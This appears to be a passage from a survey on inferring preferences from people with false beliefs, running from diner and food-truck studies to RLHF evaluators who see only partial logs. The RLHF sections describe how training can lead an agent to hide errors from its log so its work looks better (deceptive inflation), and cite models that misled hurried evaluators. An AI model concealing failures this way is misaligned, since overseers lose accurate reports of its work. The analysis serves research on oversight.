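With $c = 1$, a diner who is 90 per cent sure that the shop is open needs to prefer noodles by only 1.11, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs to prefer them by 10. The posterior that Evans and colleagues computed has this pattern. When the diner strongly believes that the shop is open, her path is most plausible if she likes noodles a lot. When she believes that it is closed, her path is equally plausible however much she likes noodles, so the analyst can't infer that taste from it. The inference about her belief also depends on the bounded priors. If the analyst assumes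 that she prefers noodles to the cafe by at most 5, the detour is justified only if she is at least 20 per cent sure that the shop is open, and the analyst can infer this only because the prior limits her tastes.

The temptation explanation requires a balance between a different pair of unknowns, the discount rate and the value of the cafe. If the cafe is worth little, no discount rate explains the path, because she would have gone straight for a donut. If it is worth a great deal compared with $k$, she could have walked past the donuts safely and would not have needed the long route.

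The family has therefore cut an unlimited list of explanations to three, but it does not determine which is right. There are about ten unknowns (two utilities for each of three kinds of food, one belief, a type, $k$ and $\alpha$) and only one path to infer them from. Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to help the diner. A helper who wrongly assumes that she knew the shop was closed will conclude that she struggles with donuts and steer her away from them, when she only needed the Noodle Shop's opening hours. A second walk would help separate the explanations. If she takes the long route again the next day, having seen the locked door and expecting it to stay locked, hope of noodles no longer explains her choice.

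### Chosen less often, preferred more

Evans and colleagues also gave the model three episodes featuring the same diner. She eats at the donut store in two of them, and in the other she takes Beth's long route to the cafe. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (plus or minus 0.05) that she prefers the cafe, whereas counting her choices would suggest that she prefers donuts.

The long route is hard to explain if she simply likes donuts more. A model without time inconsistency has to treat that episode as noise and infers that she prefers donuts. A model that allows temptation can explain all three episodes with one set of tastes, because it can infer that she values the cafe more but gives in when a donut is close.

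The second account's conclusion, that she prefers the place she chose less often, depends partly on how probable the analyst assumed high noise to be before seeing any choices. The probability that she prefers the cafe starts at 0.59, not far from even odds, and rises as Evans and colleagues lower the prior probability of high noise.

It also rests on a decision about what counts as a preference. "Prefers the cafe" means that the cafe has the higher utility before discounting. The model treats the extra weight on nearby donuts as an error, although one could argue that she really wants to eat the donut now. No path she takes could show which view is right. The choice between them is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and here it is built into the definition of $U$.

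### Asking people to judge

The diners are fictional, so Evans and colleagues tested the model by asking people to interpret the same paths. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate knowledge, and two earlier episodes had suggested that she liked the cafe best. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, and gave the highest ratings to Alice giving in to temptation and Beth avoiding it. The other explanations included wanting variety and enjoying a long walk, and the model has no component for either.

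In the next experiment, 31 people saw only Alice's path and 40 saw only Beth's. They saw no earlier episodes, were not told that the diner knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. The researchers sorted these into categories that match properties of the model. For instance, "falsely believes the Noodle Shop is open" corresponded to a prior above 0.85 that it was open. Both the people and the model now favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. In the model, this happens because temptation explains the path only for a narrow range of utilities, while the other explanations work for many. The people and the model agreed on the three most likely explanations for each path, but there were only four categories, so this may mean only that they agreed on which was least likely.

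Together, the two experiments show that temptation became people's top-ranked explanation once they knew that the diner's beliefs were correct and had seen what she usually chose.

In the last experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and said whether the diner preferred the cafe or the donut store. Evans and colleagues report that 54 per cent chose the cafe, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 points either side, and compare this with the model's 0.59. The interval includes 50 per cent, so the result does not establish that a majority of people would make the same inference as the model. The interval may also be too narrow. If each person gave one answer, 27 chose the cafe and 23 the donut store, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95 per cent margin of about 14.

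The comparison with 0.59 is also loose because an observer who had to pick one favourite, and thought the cafe 59 per cent likely to be it, would pick the cafe. If everyone reasoned like the model, nearly everyone should have picked it. A 54 per cent share fits the model only if people choose answers at random in proportion to their confidence, or if they disagree with one another and their average happens to be close to the model's. The result still counts against the idea that people infer preferences from frequencies alone, since about half of them did not.

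### The hidden parking spot

Evans and colleagues built on an earlier study that tested the belief family without temptation. In Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, visit the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

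Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model produces the same inference by considering his tastes and beliefs jointly. Its unknowns are the values of the trucks (three numbers) and his initial belief about whether the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing (two numbers). Each step has a known reward of -1, which sets the scale for the other values. Baker and colleagues allowed each truck seven possible values, from -20 to 100, and divided the possible beliefs into a similar grid.

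The student's path itself provides data that separate his desires from his beliefs. Once he sees the far spot, he has no false belief left about it, so his decision to walk back shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese by enough to justify the return walk. The value he places on Mexican food is harder to determine because he never gets to choose it. Walking round the building shows only that his belief and desire were together strong enough to justify the trip, as with the noodles. He would go if he was nearly certain the Mexican truck was there and mildly preferred it, or if he doubted it was there but craved the food. The model's estimate is an average over these possibilities, and it depends on the uniform prior.

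Sixteen people watched animations of such paths and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had believed at the start. Across 54 scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, reported a fuller analysis of 73 scenarios. The descriptions of the participants match down to the one man excluded for misunderstanding the instructions, so these are probably the same sixteen people and not a replication. The 2017 paper compares four models:

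| Model | Correlation with desire ratings | Correlation with belief ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | -0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs from the model makes it worse at predicting people's judgments about desires as well as beliefs. This is good evidence that people take ignorance into account when they judge what someone wants.

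The results for beliefs are weaker, as the last row shows most clearly. The model in that row does not represent mental states. It uses fitted weights to turn movement toward or away from each truck into a rating, and it did as well as the full model for beliefs. Baker and colleagues reply that the simpler model's predictions fall into two clusters with little variation inside them, while people's ratings are spread out. The full model's fit for desires is also limited, because it comes almost entirely from differences between seven broad types of path. Within each type, the model's predictions had almost no relation to the ratings.

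In the 2011 paper, Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer than desires because actions often point directly to what a person wants, as when she reaches for a glass, but no movement points as directly to what she thinks is in it. A second experiment in the 2017 paper supports the idea that fixing a person's values makes his beliefs easier to infer. The researchers told 176 people the order in which a diner preferred three food carts and asked them to work out from his path where the carts were. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the model based on movement.

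### When there is no true preference to find

A high correlation with human judges shows that a model interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that the interpretation is correct. Alice, Beth and the student are characters the researchers invented, so they have no real preferences to check the interpretation against. If people and the model made the same error, the correlation would be just as high.

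Baker and colleagues note that people may assume others plan sensibly even when they don't. A model built on the same assumption would match the judges closely but give wrong answers about the people they are judging. Five of the scenarios bear on this because the student takes a detour that no belief or desire in the family makes sensible. In 2011, these scenarios accounted for most of the largest gaps between the model and the ratings. The 2017 analysis leaves them out, so its correlations apply only to behaviour that the family can explain.

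Human agreement is still useful because these experiments are a way to find out which normative assumptions people share. But shared assumptions don't necessarily lead to the truth, and Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgments as a priority for further work.

### Later versions

Most recent successors keep the family of beliefs but change how they search it or what they compare it with. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) replaced the food trucks with restaurants that may be closed. A language model proposes 20 hypotheses about a diner's tastes and estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis. Bayes' rule then converts these estimates into a probability for each hypothesis. In one test, the diner goes to look at a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed and returns to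 a Chinese one. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the combined method gave a probability of 48 per cent to the sensible reading, that she likes Japanese food best and Chinese next. The same language model gave it 1 per cent when asked directly. The language model also has to infer whether the diner thinks a restaurant she cannot see is open, although the 20 hypotheses concern only her tastes. In a second test, the optimal model used for comparison assumes that she starts out 95 per cent sure that each restaurant is open. Gelpí and colleagues have no human ratings for the task. They infer that their results match human intuition because the 2011 study's model fitted people's judgments of similar scenes.

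*AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that chooses the family of false beliefs for the researcher. The system proposes a model of the agent, including which mental variables matter, and repeatedly adjusts that model for the case at hand. This makes the analyst less likely to omit the right kind of mistake, but a larger set of candidate mistakes also leaves more ways to explain the same behaviour.

Chen, Chung and colleagues (2026) test ignorance more cleanly in *POPKI*. An animated block repeatedly approaches one object. In some films it can also see a second object, and in others a barrier hides that object from it. The model treats each object as either known or unknown to the block. When the barriers are gone and the block goes to the other object, viewers who know that it had seen both all along are surprised, and viewers who know that it had seen only one are much less so. As in the Noodle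 Shop, choosing the only option one knows about reveals nothing about how it compares with the rest. The model's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the surprise of 84 adults, though the benchmark is again human judgment.

In all these studies, the person can learn about something only by seeing it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider someone who starts out acting badly and improves with experience. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her reward function, and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

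Simulation can supply the true beliefs and preferences that data on real people lack. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 places in six categories. Every place is open, but each pedestrian believes that certain ones are closed. That allows about 17 million possible sets of beliefs, of which the simulation uses ten. The researchers set each pedestrian's beliefs and preferences, so they could use them as labels to train a neural network. They explicitly do not claim that behaviour alone would identify the beliefs or the preferences.

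The network infers false beliefs mainly from changes in habit. If a pedestrian usually visits a place but has not done so lately, she may think it has closed. Each simulated pedestrian's preferences stay fixed, which acts as a kind of exclusion restriction, so a change in her habits must come from a change in her beliefs. A real person might also stop visiting because she had grown tired of the place, and her record would look the same.

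## Evaluators who see only part of what an AI did

Like the diners and pedestrians, people who help train AI systems have to guess about what they cannot see, in their case parts of what the AI did. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, an evaluator compares two samples of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and further training adjusts the system to score highly on that function. If the evaluator is wrong about what happened, her mistake can distort the inferred values and then the system's behaviour.

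A trajectory $\tau$ is everything that happened from start to finish, and its return $G(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards. If the evaluator sees whole trajectories and chooses by softmax, her log-odds of preferring one to another are proportional to the difference in their returns. Unlimited comparisons then determine every return up to one added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

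Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider an evaluator who sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file. Her belief $B(\tau|o)$ gives a probability to each trajectory that might lie behind it, and she judges the observation by its average return under that belief:

$$\log \frac{\Pr(o \text{ over } o')}{\Pr(o' \text{ over } o)} = \beta\left[\sum_\tau B(\tau|o)\,G(\tau) - \sum_\tau B(\tau|o')\,G(\tau)\right].$$

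The constant $\beta$ sets how consistent her choices are. Her belief can be any set of probabilities. As in the lake example, beliefs and values affect her choices only through their product.

### A missing error message

In one example, an AI agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. Working drivers are worth 1 to the evaluator and working CUDA another 10, while a failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator also dislikes the concealment.

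She reads only the log. If it reports the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Suppose she thinks these equally likely. The first has a return of 1 and the second of -5, so she values the log at -2. A log that shows the failure is worth -4 to her. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's options after installing the drivers are:

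| Policy | True average return | Average return in the evaluator's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | -2 |
| Try CUDA, log any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, discard any errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns the right-hand column and trains the agent to discard the errors. Let $p_H$ be the probability she gives to a drivers-only log hiding a failure. That log looks better to her than a visible failure whenever $1 - 6p_H > -4$, so discarding the errors works as long as $p_H$ is below about 83 per cent.

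Greater suspicion can cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10 per cent of the time, and the evaluator is 90 per cent sure that a log showing only the drivers hides a failure. Stopping after the drivers is now the best policy, with a return of 1, but she values the resulting log at -4.4. Trying CUDA with normal logging has an average return of -2.5, and her valuation of it has the same average. Ordinary RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because she rates a log that shows the failure above one that shows only the drivers.

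Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They define both using the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the returns of a policy's trajectories and the average amount by which she underestimates them. A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it increases the overestimation and looks better to her. It shows overjustification if it reduces the underestimation but is actually worse than the reference policy. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

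They prove that these are the only ways for ordinary RLHF to go wrong in this setting, provided that each state always produces the same observation and the comparisons are unlimited. A policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. If RLHF prefers a worse policy to the best one, the worse policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return, so the gap between its returns is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

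### Reward differences that the belief matrix hides

An analyst who knew the evaluator's beliefs could try to correct for them. The beliefs form a matrix $B$ with one row for each observation and one column for each trajectory. The CUDA example has five possible logs and eight trajectories, so an unrestricted matrix would have 35 free numbers. Lang and colleagues assume that the evaluator considers only trajectories that would produce the log she sees, which leaves three free numbers. They also assume that she is equally suspicious of a drivers-only log and an empty one, which leaves two.

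Suppose the analyst knows all of these numbers exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that another return function $\tilde G$ fits her comparisons if and only if

$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad\text{with } BG' = 0,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ is a return function that some reward function can produce. The condition $BG' = 0$ means that the changes in $G'$ average out to zero under her belief about every observation. They call the set of all such $G'$ the ambiguity. Unlike potential shaping, which in this setting changes returns only by a constant, it can change which policy is best.

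In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent discarded errors. If the evaluator thinks these two cases are equally likely, her choices reveal only their average value, which is 10. Her choices would be the same if an ordinary success were worth 0 and a success with errors discarded were worth 20. An agent trained on those values would discard errors.

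The theorem also allows a change that is harder to spot. With $p_H = 0.5$, suppose the penalty for a hidden failure is 2 instead of 6, the penalty for a visible failure is 3 instead of 5, and the value of a success is 12 instead of 10. Each of the five logs then rises in value by exactly 2, so the evaluator's comparisons stay the same, but a hidden failure is now better than a visible one. Even an analyst who knows her beliefs perfectly can't tell from her comparisons whether she minds concealment. A log that also recorded the agent's commands would settle both questions.

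Another example leaves no ambiguity about what the evaluator values. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation normally leaves no message, so if the log shows only Python, the agent may have stopped there or installed NumPy silently. Rewards belong to states and add up along a trajectory, so the analyst can work out the value of stopping from the other, unambiguous logs. The analyst can then use the evaluator's belief about what happened to find the value of a silent success by subtraction.

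Lang and colleagues also ran simulations of both examples. They set the evaluator's beliefs by hand and gave the learning program her exact choice probabilities. Ordinary RLHF produced a suboptimal policy in all four settings that they report in detail. A version that used her belief matrix found the best policy in three of them. The exception was the CUDA example with even odds throughout, where the agent still learned to discard errors. Some ambiguity remained in one of the three successes, which they attribute to luck. They also construct a case in which some return functions that fit the comparisons lead to worse policies than ignoring the evaluator's partial view would.

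No analyst will know a real evaluator's beliefs exactly, but a further theorem, like the robustness theorems for demonstrations, limits the effect of small errors. If there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed matrix causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The multiplier can be large, however, if the matrix nearly hides some difference in returns.

### Faults that an evaluator sometimes notices

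Nobody reading a log of several thousand lines assigns probabilities to complete trajectories. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, which are the properties of a trajectory that the evaluator cares about. Feature $i$ is really present in trajectory $\tau$ to degree $\lambda_i(\tau)$, and on seeing observation $o$ she believes that it is present to degree $\epsilon_i(o)$. If feature $i$ is worth $R_i$ to her, the true return and her rating are

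$$G(\tau) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\tau)\,R_i, \qquad G_{\mathcal O}(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\,R_i.$$

The main theory assumes that the evaluator gives numerical ratings. A belief model consists of the list of features, their true degrees, their believed degrees and the set of values $R$ that the analyst considers possible. The ambiguity now consists of the differences in return that result from changing $R$ in ways that don't affect any rating. Lang and Forré call a model complete if it leaves no ambiguity.

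In one example, an evaluator rates blocks of computer code whose relevant features are security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. If she never notices vulnerabilities, her ratings do not depend on how good or bad she considers them, so a reward function that favours vulnerable code fits her ratings as well as the true one does.

Adding one block in which she does notice a vulnerability fixes the problem. Suppose she rates it 2, and rates another block 7 because she thinks it is valid and has no other notable features. The second block also contains a vulnerability, but she missed it. As far as she knows, the blocks differ only in the vulnerability, so its value to her is $2 - 7 = -5$. Her mistake about the second block does not distort this estimate, because the analyst knows about the mistake.

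An analyst who wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed both vulnerabilities would see two blocks with identical features and different ratings. If her other ratings had already fixed the value of validity at 7, least squares would average the two blocks and estimate the value of a vulnerability at -2.5, half its real size. The analyst could at least tell from the contradictory ratings that the belief model is misspecified. If the evaluator had missed both vulnerabilities and rated both blocks 7, the analyst would conclude that she doesn't mind vulnerabilities, and nothing in the ratings would look wrong.

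### Covering an unknown belief model

The analyst in this example knows which features matter to the evaluator and which faults she misses. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by letting the analyst use a belief model that covers the true one. This means that for any values the true model allows, the analyst's model allows some values, possibly different ones, that imply exactly the same return for every trajectory and the same rating for every observation.

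The analyst's model can cover the evaluator's without matching it exactly, because the two models can use different features. The analyst may describe code by thousands of technical measurements while the evaluator thinks in terms of "simple" and "valid". Covering requires only that some fixed linear formula turns the analyst's features into hers, and that the same formula turns the analyst's account of what she noticed into what she actually noticed. The formula has to exist, but the analyst doesn't need to find it. Lang and Forré prove that if the covering model is also complete, any values in it that reproduce her ratings also give the correct returns.

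However, the covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and may have more. If two sets of values produce the same ratings but different returns in the true model, the covering model must be able to represent both, so that ambiguity remains. It may also allow values that the true model rules out, and some of these may differ in ways that don't affect the ratings.

They illustrate this with a hand and a button on a grid of four squares. The evaluator watches from below, so she can tell left from right but cannot see how high anything is. She can also see when the hand presses. The true reward is 1 for pressing while the hand is on the button, and the analyst knows only that nothing except pressing earns a reward. The evaluator doesn't care which way round the scene is, so for her there are three cases: the hand and the button share a square, are side by side, or are diagonally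 opposite.

An analyst who instead lists all 16 arrangements can still cover her model. There is no ambiguity if he also requires arrangements that are rotations or reflections of one another to earn the same reward, though this restricts her values rather than her beliefs. Without that requirement, his model still covers hers, but he could give pressing a reward of 1 in one side-by-side arrangement and -1 in its top-to-bottom mirror image. The two look identical from below and she thinks them equally likely, so the rewards cancel in every rating. Moving from 3 free rewards to 16 makes the model more general but introduces this ambiguity.

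In practice, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. To imitate the evaluator's beliefs, one could show the model only what she saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. This idea is preliminary, and they have not tested it. Covering can fail if the model detects vulnerabilities that the evaluator misses, and an analyst probably couldn't check for this without already knowing what the evaluator misses. The theory also requires covering to be exact, and Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work.

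### Guessing how a fragment continues

An evaluator can see everything in a clip and still be wrong about what would happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of a robot that has to reach a treasure quickly. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge of a grid, and the other shows two steps along another route. Evaluators who want the same thing will prefer the first clip if they think the robot will reappear on the right after leaving the left edge, and the second if they think the left edge is a dead end.

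Many RLHF methods assume that evaluators judge a clip only by the rewards in it, so these methods can't account for evaluators' beliefs. An alternative scores each step by how much worse it is than the best available action. That score depends on the evaluator's beliefs, but the method assumes they are correct. If the evaluator wrongly thinks that the grid wraps around, an AI system with a correct model of the grid will conclude that she attaches a large reward to the left edge.

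Marklund and Van Roy use the bootstrapped return, which adds the evaluator's estimate of everything still to come:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is how well she expects things to go from the state where the clip ends, and it may be wildly wrong. This belief family has one number per state, so 10 numbers for 10 states, where an unrestricted internal dynamics model with four actions had 360. The analyst learns only how promising each square looks to the evaluator, not what she believes about the grid, but that is enough to recover $r$.

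The two clips in the example would not be enough to tell whether the evaluator's choice comes from a false belief about the left edge or a liking for it, because both clips start from the same square. In a world without chance, potential shaping of the rewards, with each estimate changed from $V$ to $V + \Phi$ to match, changes a clip's score only by $\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for any two clips with the same start. Comparing clips with different lengths and different starts removes this ambiguity. For instance, a choice between two positions, with no steps taken, depends only on $V$.

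The main theorem of Marklund and Van Roy assumes preferences over all partial trajectories, or clips, including those of zero length. Its two axioms are that some reward function expresses what the evaluator wants over an infinite future, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the infinite future she imagines following from it. Under these axioms, if a reward function $r$ and estimates $V$ together reproduce her preferences between clips, then $r$ alone correctly gives her preferences over infinite futures.

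The evaluator may imagine a future that follows false dynamics, but the long-run frequency of each state in that future must not depend on the starting state. As the proof shows, her choices reveal each reward relative to the long-run average she expects. If that average is the same from every state, a false belief about it shifts all rewards equally, which is harmless. The family therefore allows errors about where the robot is heading, but it excludes an evaluator who thinks that one wrong turn would trap the robot forever while other routes would not.

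Marklund and Van Roy report that, in simulations, their method recovered the reward function even when choices were based on false beliefs. The method also works for evaluators who ignore the future, since $V$ can then be zero. But methods that leave out $V$ do not in general recover the right rewards from people who look ahead.

### When the learner's own guess is wrong

The learning program may also be mistaken about hidden facts. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) analyse a program that cannot see the true state, which might include what a user intends. The program estimates from data how the hidden state changes and what observations each state produces. It then uses Bayes' rule to form beliefs about the state at each step, and fits rewards to people's comparisons using those beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci therefore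 bound the program's error, not the evaluator's.

An error in the estimated model enters again at every step, so the program's beliefs could drift further and further from the right ones. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that this does not happen if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

This is a mixing condition, meaning that the influence of past states must fade quickly enough. The number $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the distributions of next states from any two current states under the same action. It is 1 if the current state makes no difference to the next one and 0 if, under some action, some pair of states can never lead to the same next state. Similarly, $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce.

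When the condition holds, the expected error in the program's belief after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c,$$

where $c$ grows with the errors in the estimated model. With $\kappa_P = 0.8$ and $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the bound never exceeds $2c$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ the limit is $10c$.

This belief error then distorts the features that the program uses to explain people's comparisons. The bound on the reward error has three parts. The first comes from the limited number of comparisons and vanishes as more are collected. The second comes from the belief error, and more comparisons don't remove it as long as the estimated model stays the same. The third comes from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the data barely distinguish some features.

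The mixing condition is strict. If $\kappa_\Phi = 0.5$, the overlap $\kappa_P$ must exceed 0.6. If part of the hidden state never changes, such as a goal that a user keeps throughout a conversation, then $\kappa_P = 0$ and no value of $\kappa_\Phi$ satisfies the condition. Zolnouri and Cayci give users' goals and beliefs as examples of hidden states, but the bound covers these only if they change readily. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method might still work when the condition fails. Zolnouri and Cayci's experiments use synthetic data.

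### Evidence from real evaluators

None of these four papers measures what real evaluators believe, but they cite evidence from people about the effects of such beliefs. Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment by Amodei and colleagues in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved of it for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which language models trained with RLHF misled people who had little time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the rewards that Christiano and colleagues learned from comparisons in 2017 partly reflected what was about to happen in a clip, which suggests that evaluators look ahead.

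These results show that evaluators make mistakes and that training can exploit them, but they do not provide the numbers in a belief matrix. To estimate those numbers for the CUDA example, a researcher would have to show people a drivers-only log, an empty log and a log of a successful installation, and ask how likely it is in each case that the agent had discarded its error messages. The answers would also show whether the same few numbers describe different evaluators or whether each evaluator needs a separate belief matrix.

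## Misjudged physics: the Lunar Lander study and priors that keep beliefs near reality

A questionnaire can show what an evaluator thinks a log doesn't show, but many physical beliefs are hard to put into words. A tennis player who keeps hitting the ball into the net is wrong about how it will fly, but she probably couldn't describe what she expects. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) infers such beliefs from what people do when the analyst already knows their goal. The analyst can then use those beliefs to infer goals he doesn't know.

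They assume that a person acts nearly optimally under her internal dynamics model, even when her actions turn out badly. One of their motivating examples is a 1981 study by Caramazza and colleagues, in which people judging the flight of projectiles tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone who ignores or underestimates inertia while steering a sliding puck keeps pushing until it reaches the target, so it slides past. An analyst who assumes that she understands inertia has to attribute the overshoot to carelessness or to a preference for the far side of the target.

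### Fitting a belief through the soft Bellman equation

A program normally learns how a world works from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Such records don't reveal the demonstrator's beliefs, because what guided her was the next state she expected, which may never have occurred. Reddy and colleagues look for traces of her expectations in her choices. They watch her on several training tasks with known rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$. Each task has its own values $Q_i$ and $V_i$, but she has the same internal dynamics model $\hat p$ throughout. The soft Bellman error measures how badly a candidate set of values fits a candidate belief:

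$$\delta_i(s,a) = Q_i(s,a) - \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'|s,a)\,\big[r_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

If this error is zero for every state and action, then $Q_i$ contains exactly the values that someone with the belief $\hat p$ would arrive at. The ideal fit makes her observed choices as likely as possible while keeping every error at zero. Finding it exactly is intractable when positions and speeds vary continuously, so Reddy and colleagues use a penalty method, which tolerates small errors but charges for them. It minimises

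$$\sum_{i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\ \text{observed}} -\log \pi_i(a|s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2 .$$

The first part is small when softmax choice predicts what she did. The second is small when the values are consistent with the belief, and the constant $\rho$ sets its weight. With $\rho = 0$, the values could be fitted to her choices alone, and the belief could be anything. In continuous tasks, the program checks this consistency only at states sampled from random play. It also assumes she believes each action has one certain outcome, which reduces the sum over next states to a single term.

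The method assumes that her beliefs stay fixed while the analyst watches, and that the analyst knows the real dynamics.

### Why one task is not enough

Suppose a simulated user moves around a grid with four buttons and always heads for the same target square. Her behaviour then fits the bizarre belief that every button takes her straight to the target from anywhere. Reddy and colleagues describe this as the degenerate solution for a single task, in which the fitted belief always predicts the best next state for that one goal, whatever she presses. This belief makes all four buttons equally good, so under softmax choice she would press at random. But if she instead believes that the button she presses most at each square is the most likely to reach the target, the belief can fit almost any pattern of pressing, sensible or not.

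Their first remedy is to observe her doing several tasks. If she presses Left on the same square while heading for two different targets, Left cannot reliably take her straight to both.

Even several tasks may leave much of a user's belief undetermined. The test grid has 49 squares, each of which can serve as a target. An unrestricted belief needs 48 free numbers for each of the 196 pairs of square and button, or 9,408 (setting aside the edges of the grid). The rewards are known, so they add no unknowns. But each task supplies at most 147 numbers, three per square, so all 49 tasks together supply at most 7,203, which is too few to determine an arbitrary belief. The simulated users' beliefs were easier to find because these users believed each button had one certain effect. Such a belief is made up entirely of zeros and ones, and the fact that probabilities cannot fall below zero can help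 to determine it.

The second remedy is the action intent prior. It allows the user to confuse one action's effect with another's, but not to imagine effects that no action has:

$$\hat p(s'|s,a) = \sum_{b} p(s'|s,b)\,f(b|s,a).$$

Here $p$ is the real dynamics, and $f(b|s,a)$ is the probability she assigns to pressing $a$ having the effect that $b$ really has. Reddy and colleagues call this a prior, but it rules out any belief that doesn't fit this form.

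Suppose each button really moves her one square in its own direction nine times in ten and otherwise does nothing. She is confused about Left, and gives it an 80 per cent chance of working like Down and a 20 per cent chance of working like Left. Her beliefs about pressing Left are then:

| Result of pressing Left | Calculation | Believed probability |
|---|---|---|
| One square down | 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.72 |
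| One square left | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| No movement | 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Anything else | | 0 |

She can no longer believe that pressing a button causes a jump to a distant target, which rules out the degenerate solution. Her belief has only three free numbers for each pair of square and button, or 588 in all, and four tasks might provide enough data to estimate them.

A drawback of the restriction is that she can't believe any button always works, since every button really fails one time in ten. The action intent prior would also exclude both kinds of mistake in the lake example. The walker can only cross or turn back, so she could confuse setting out across the ice with going home, but she could not think the ice safer than it is.

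### Scrambled buttons and missing inertia

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose beliefs they had chosen. One user's buttons were scrambled the same way on every square, so that, for instance, Left always moved her down. Another user's buttons were scrambled differently in different parts of the grid. With 1,000 demonstrations per task, the inferred beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the uniform scramble was much easier to learn. The action intent prior helped with the uniform scramble but had mixed effects with the varying one.

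A second experiment simulated missing inertia. The user moves a point around a square with four arrow keys. Along each axis, the position $x$ and velocity $v$ respond to a key press $u$ according to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,v_t + b\,u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = c\,v_t + d\,u_t.$$

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality: keys accelerate the point, which then keeps moving | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
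| The user's belief: keys move the point directly, and it stops by itself | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Acting on this belief, she swings back and forth around the target or flies off the edge. The method recovered her belief correctly, with four numbers for each axis. It used 49 tasks with known rewards and 1,000 demonstrations of each. (In discussing their limitations, Reddy and colleagues say that they fitted at most seven belief parameters in continuous tasks, but their appendix lists eight for this one.)

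The test closest to the problem of inferring values used the grid and the uniform scramble again. The program first learned the user's belief from tasks with known rewards. It then used that belief in an otherwise standard inverse reinforcement learning method to fit a reward value for each square from her actions on a task with an unknown reward. Reddy and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by optimising a policy for it and measuring how much true reward that policy collected.

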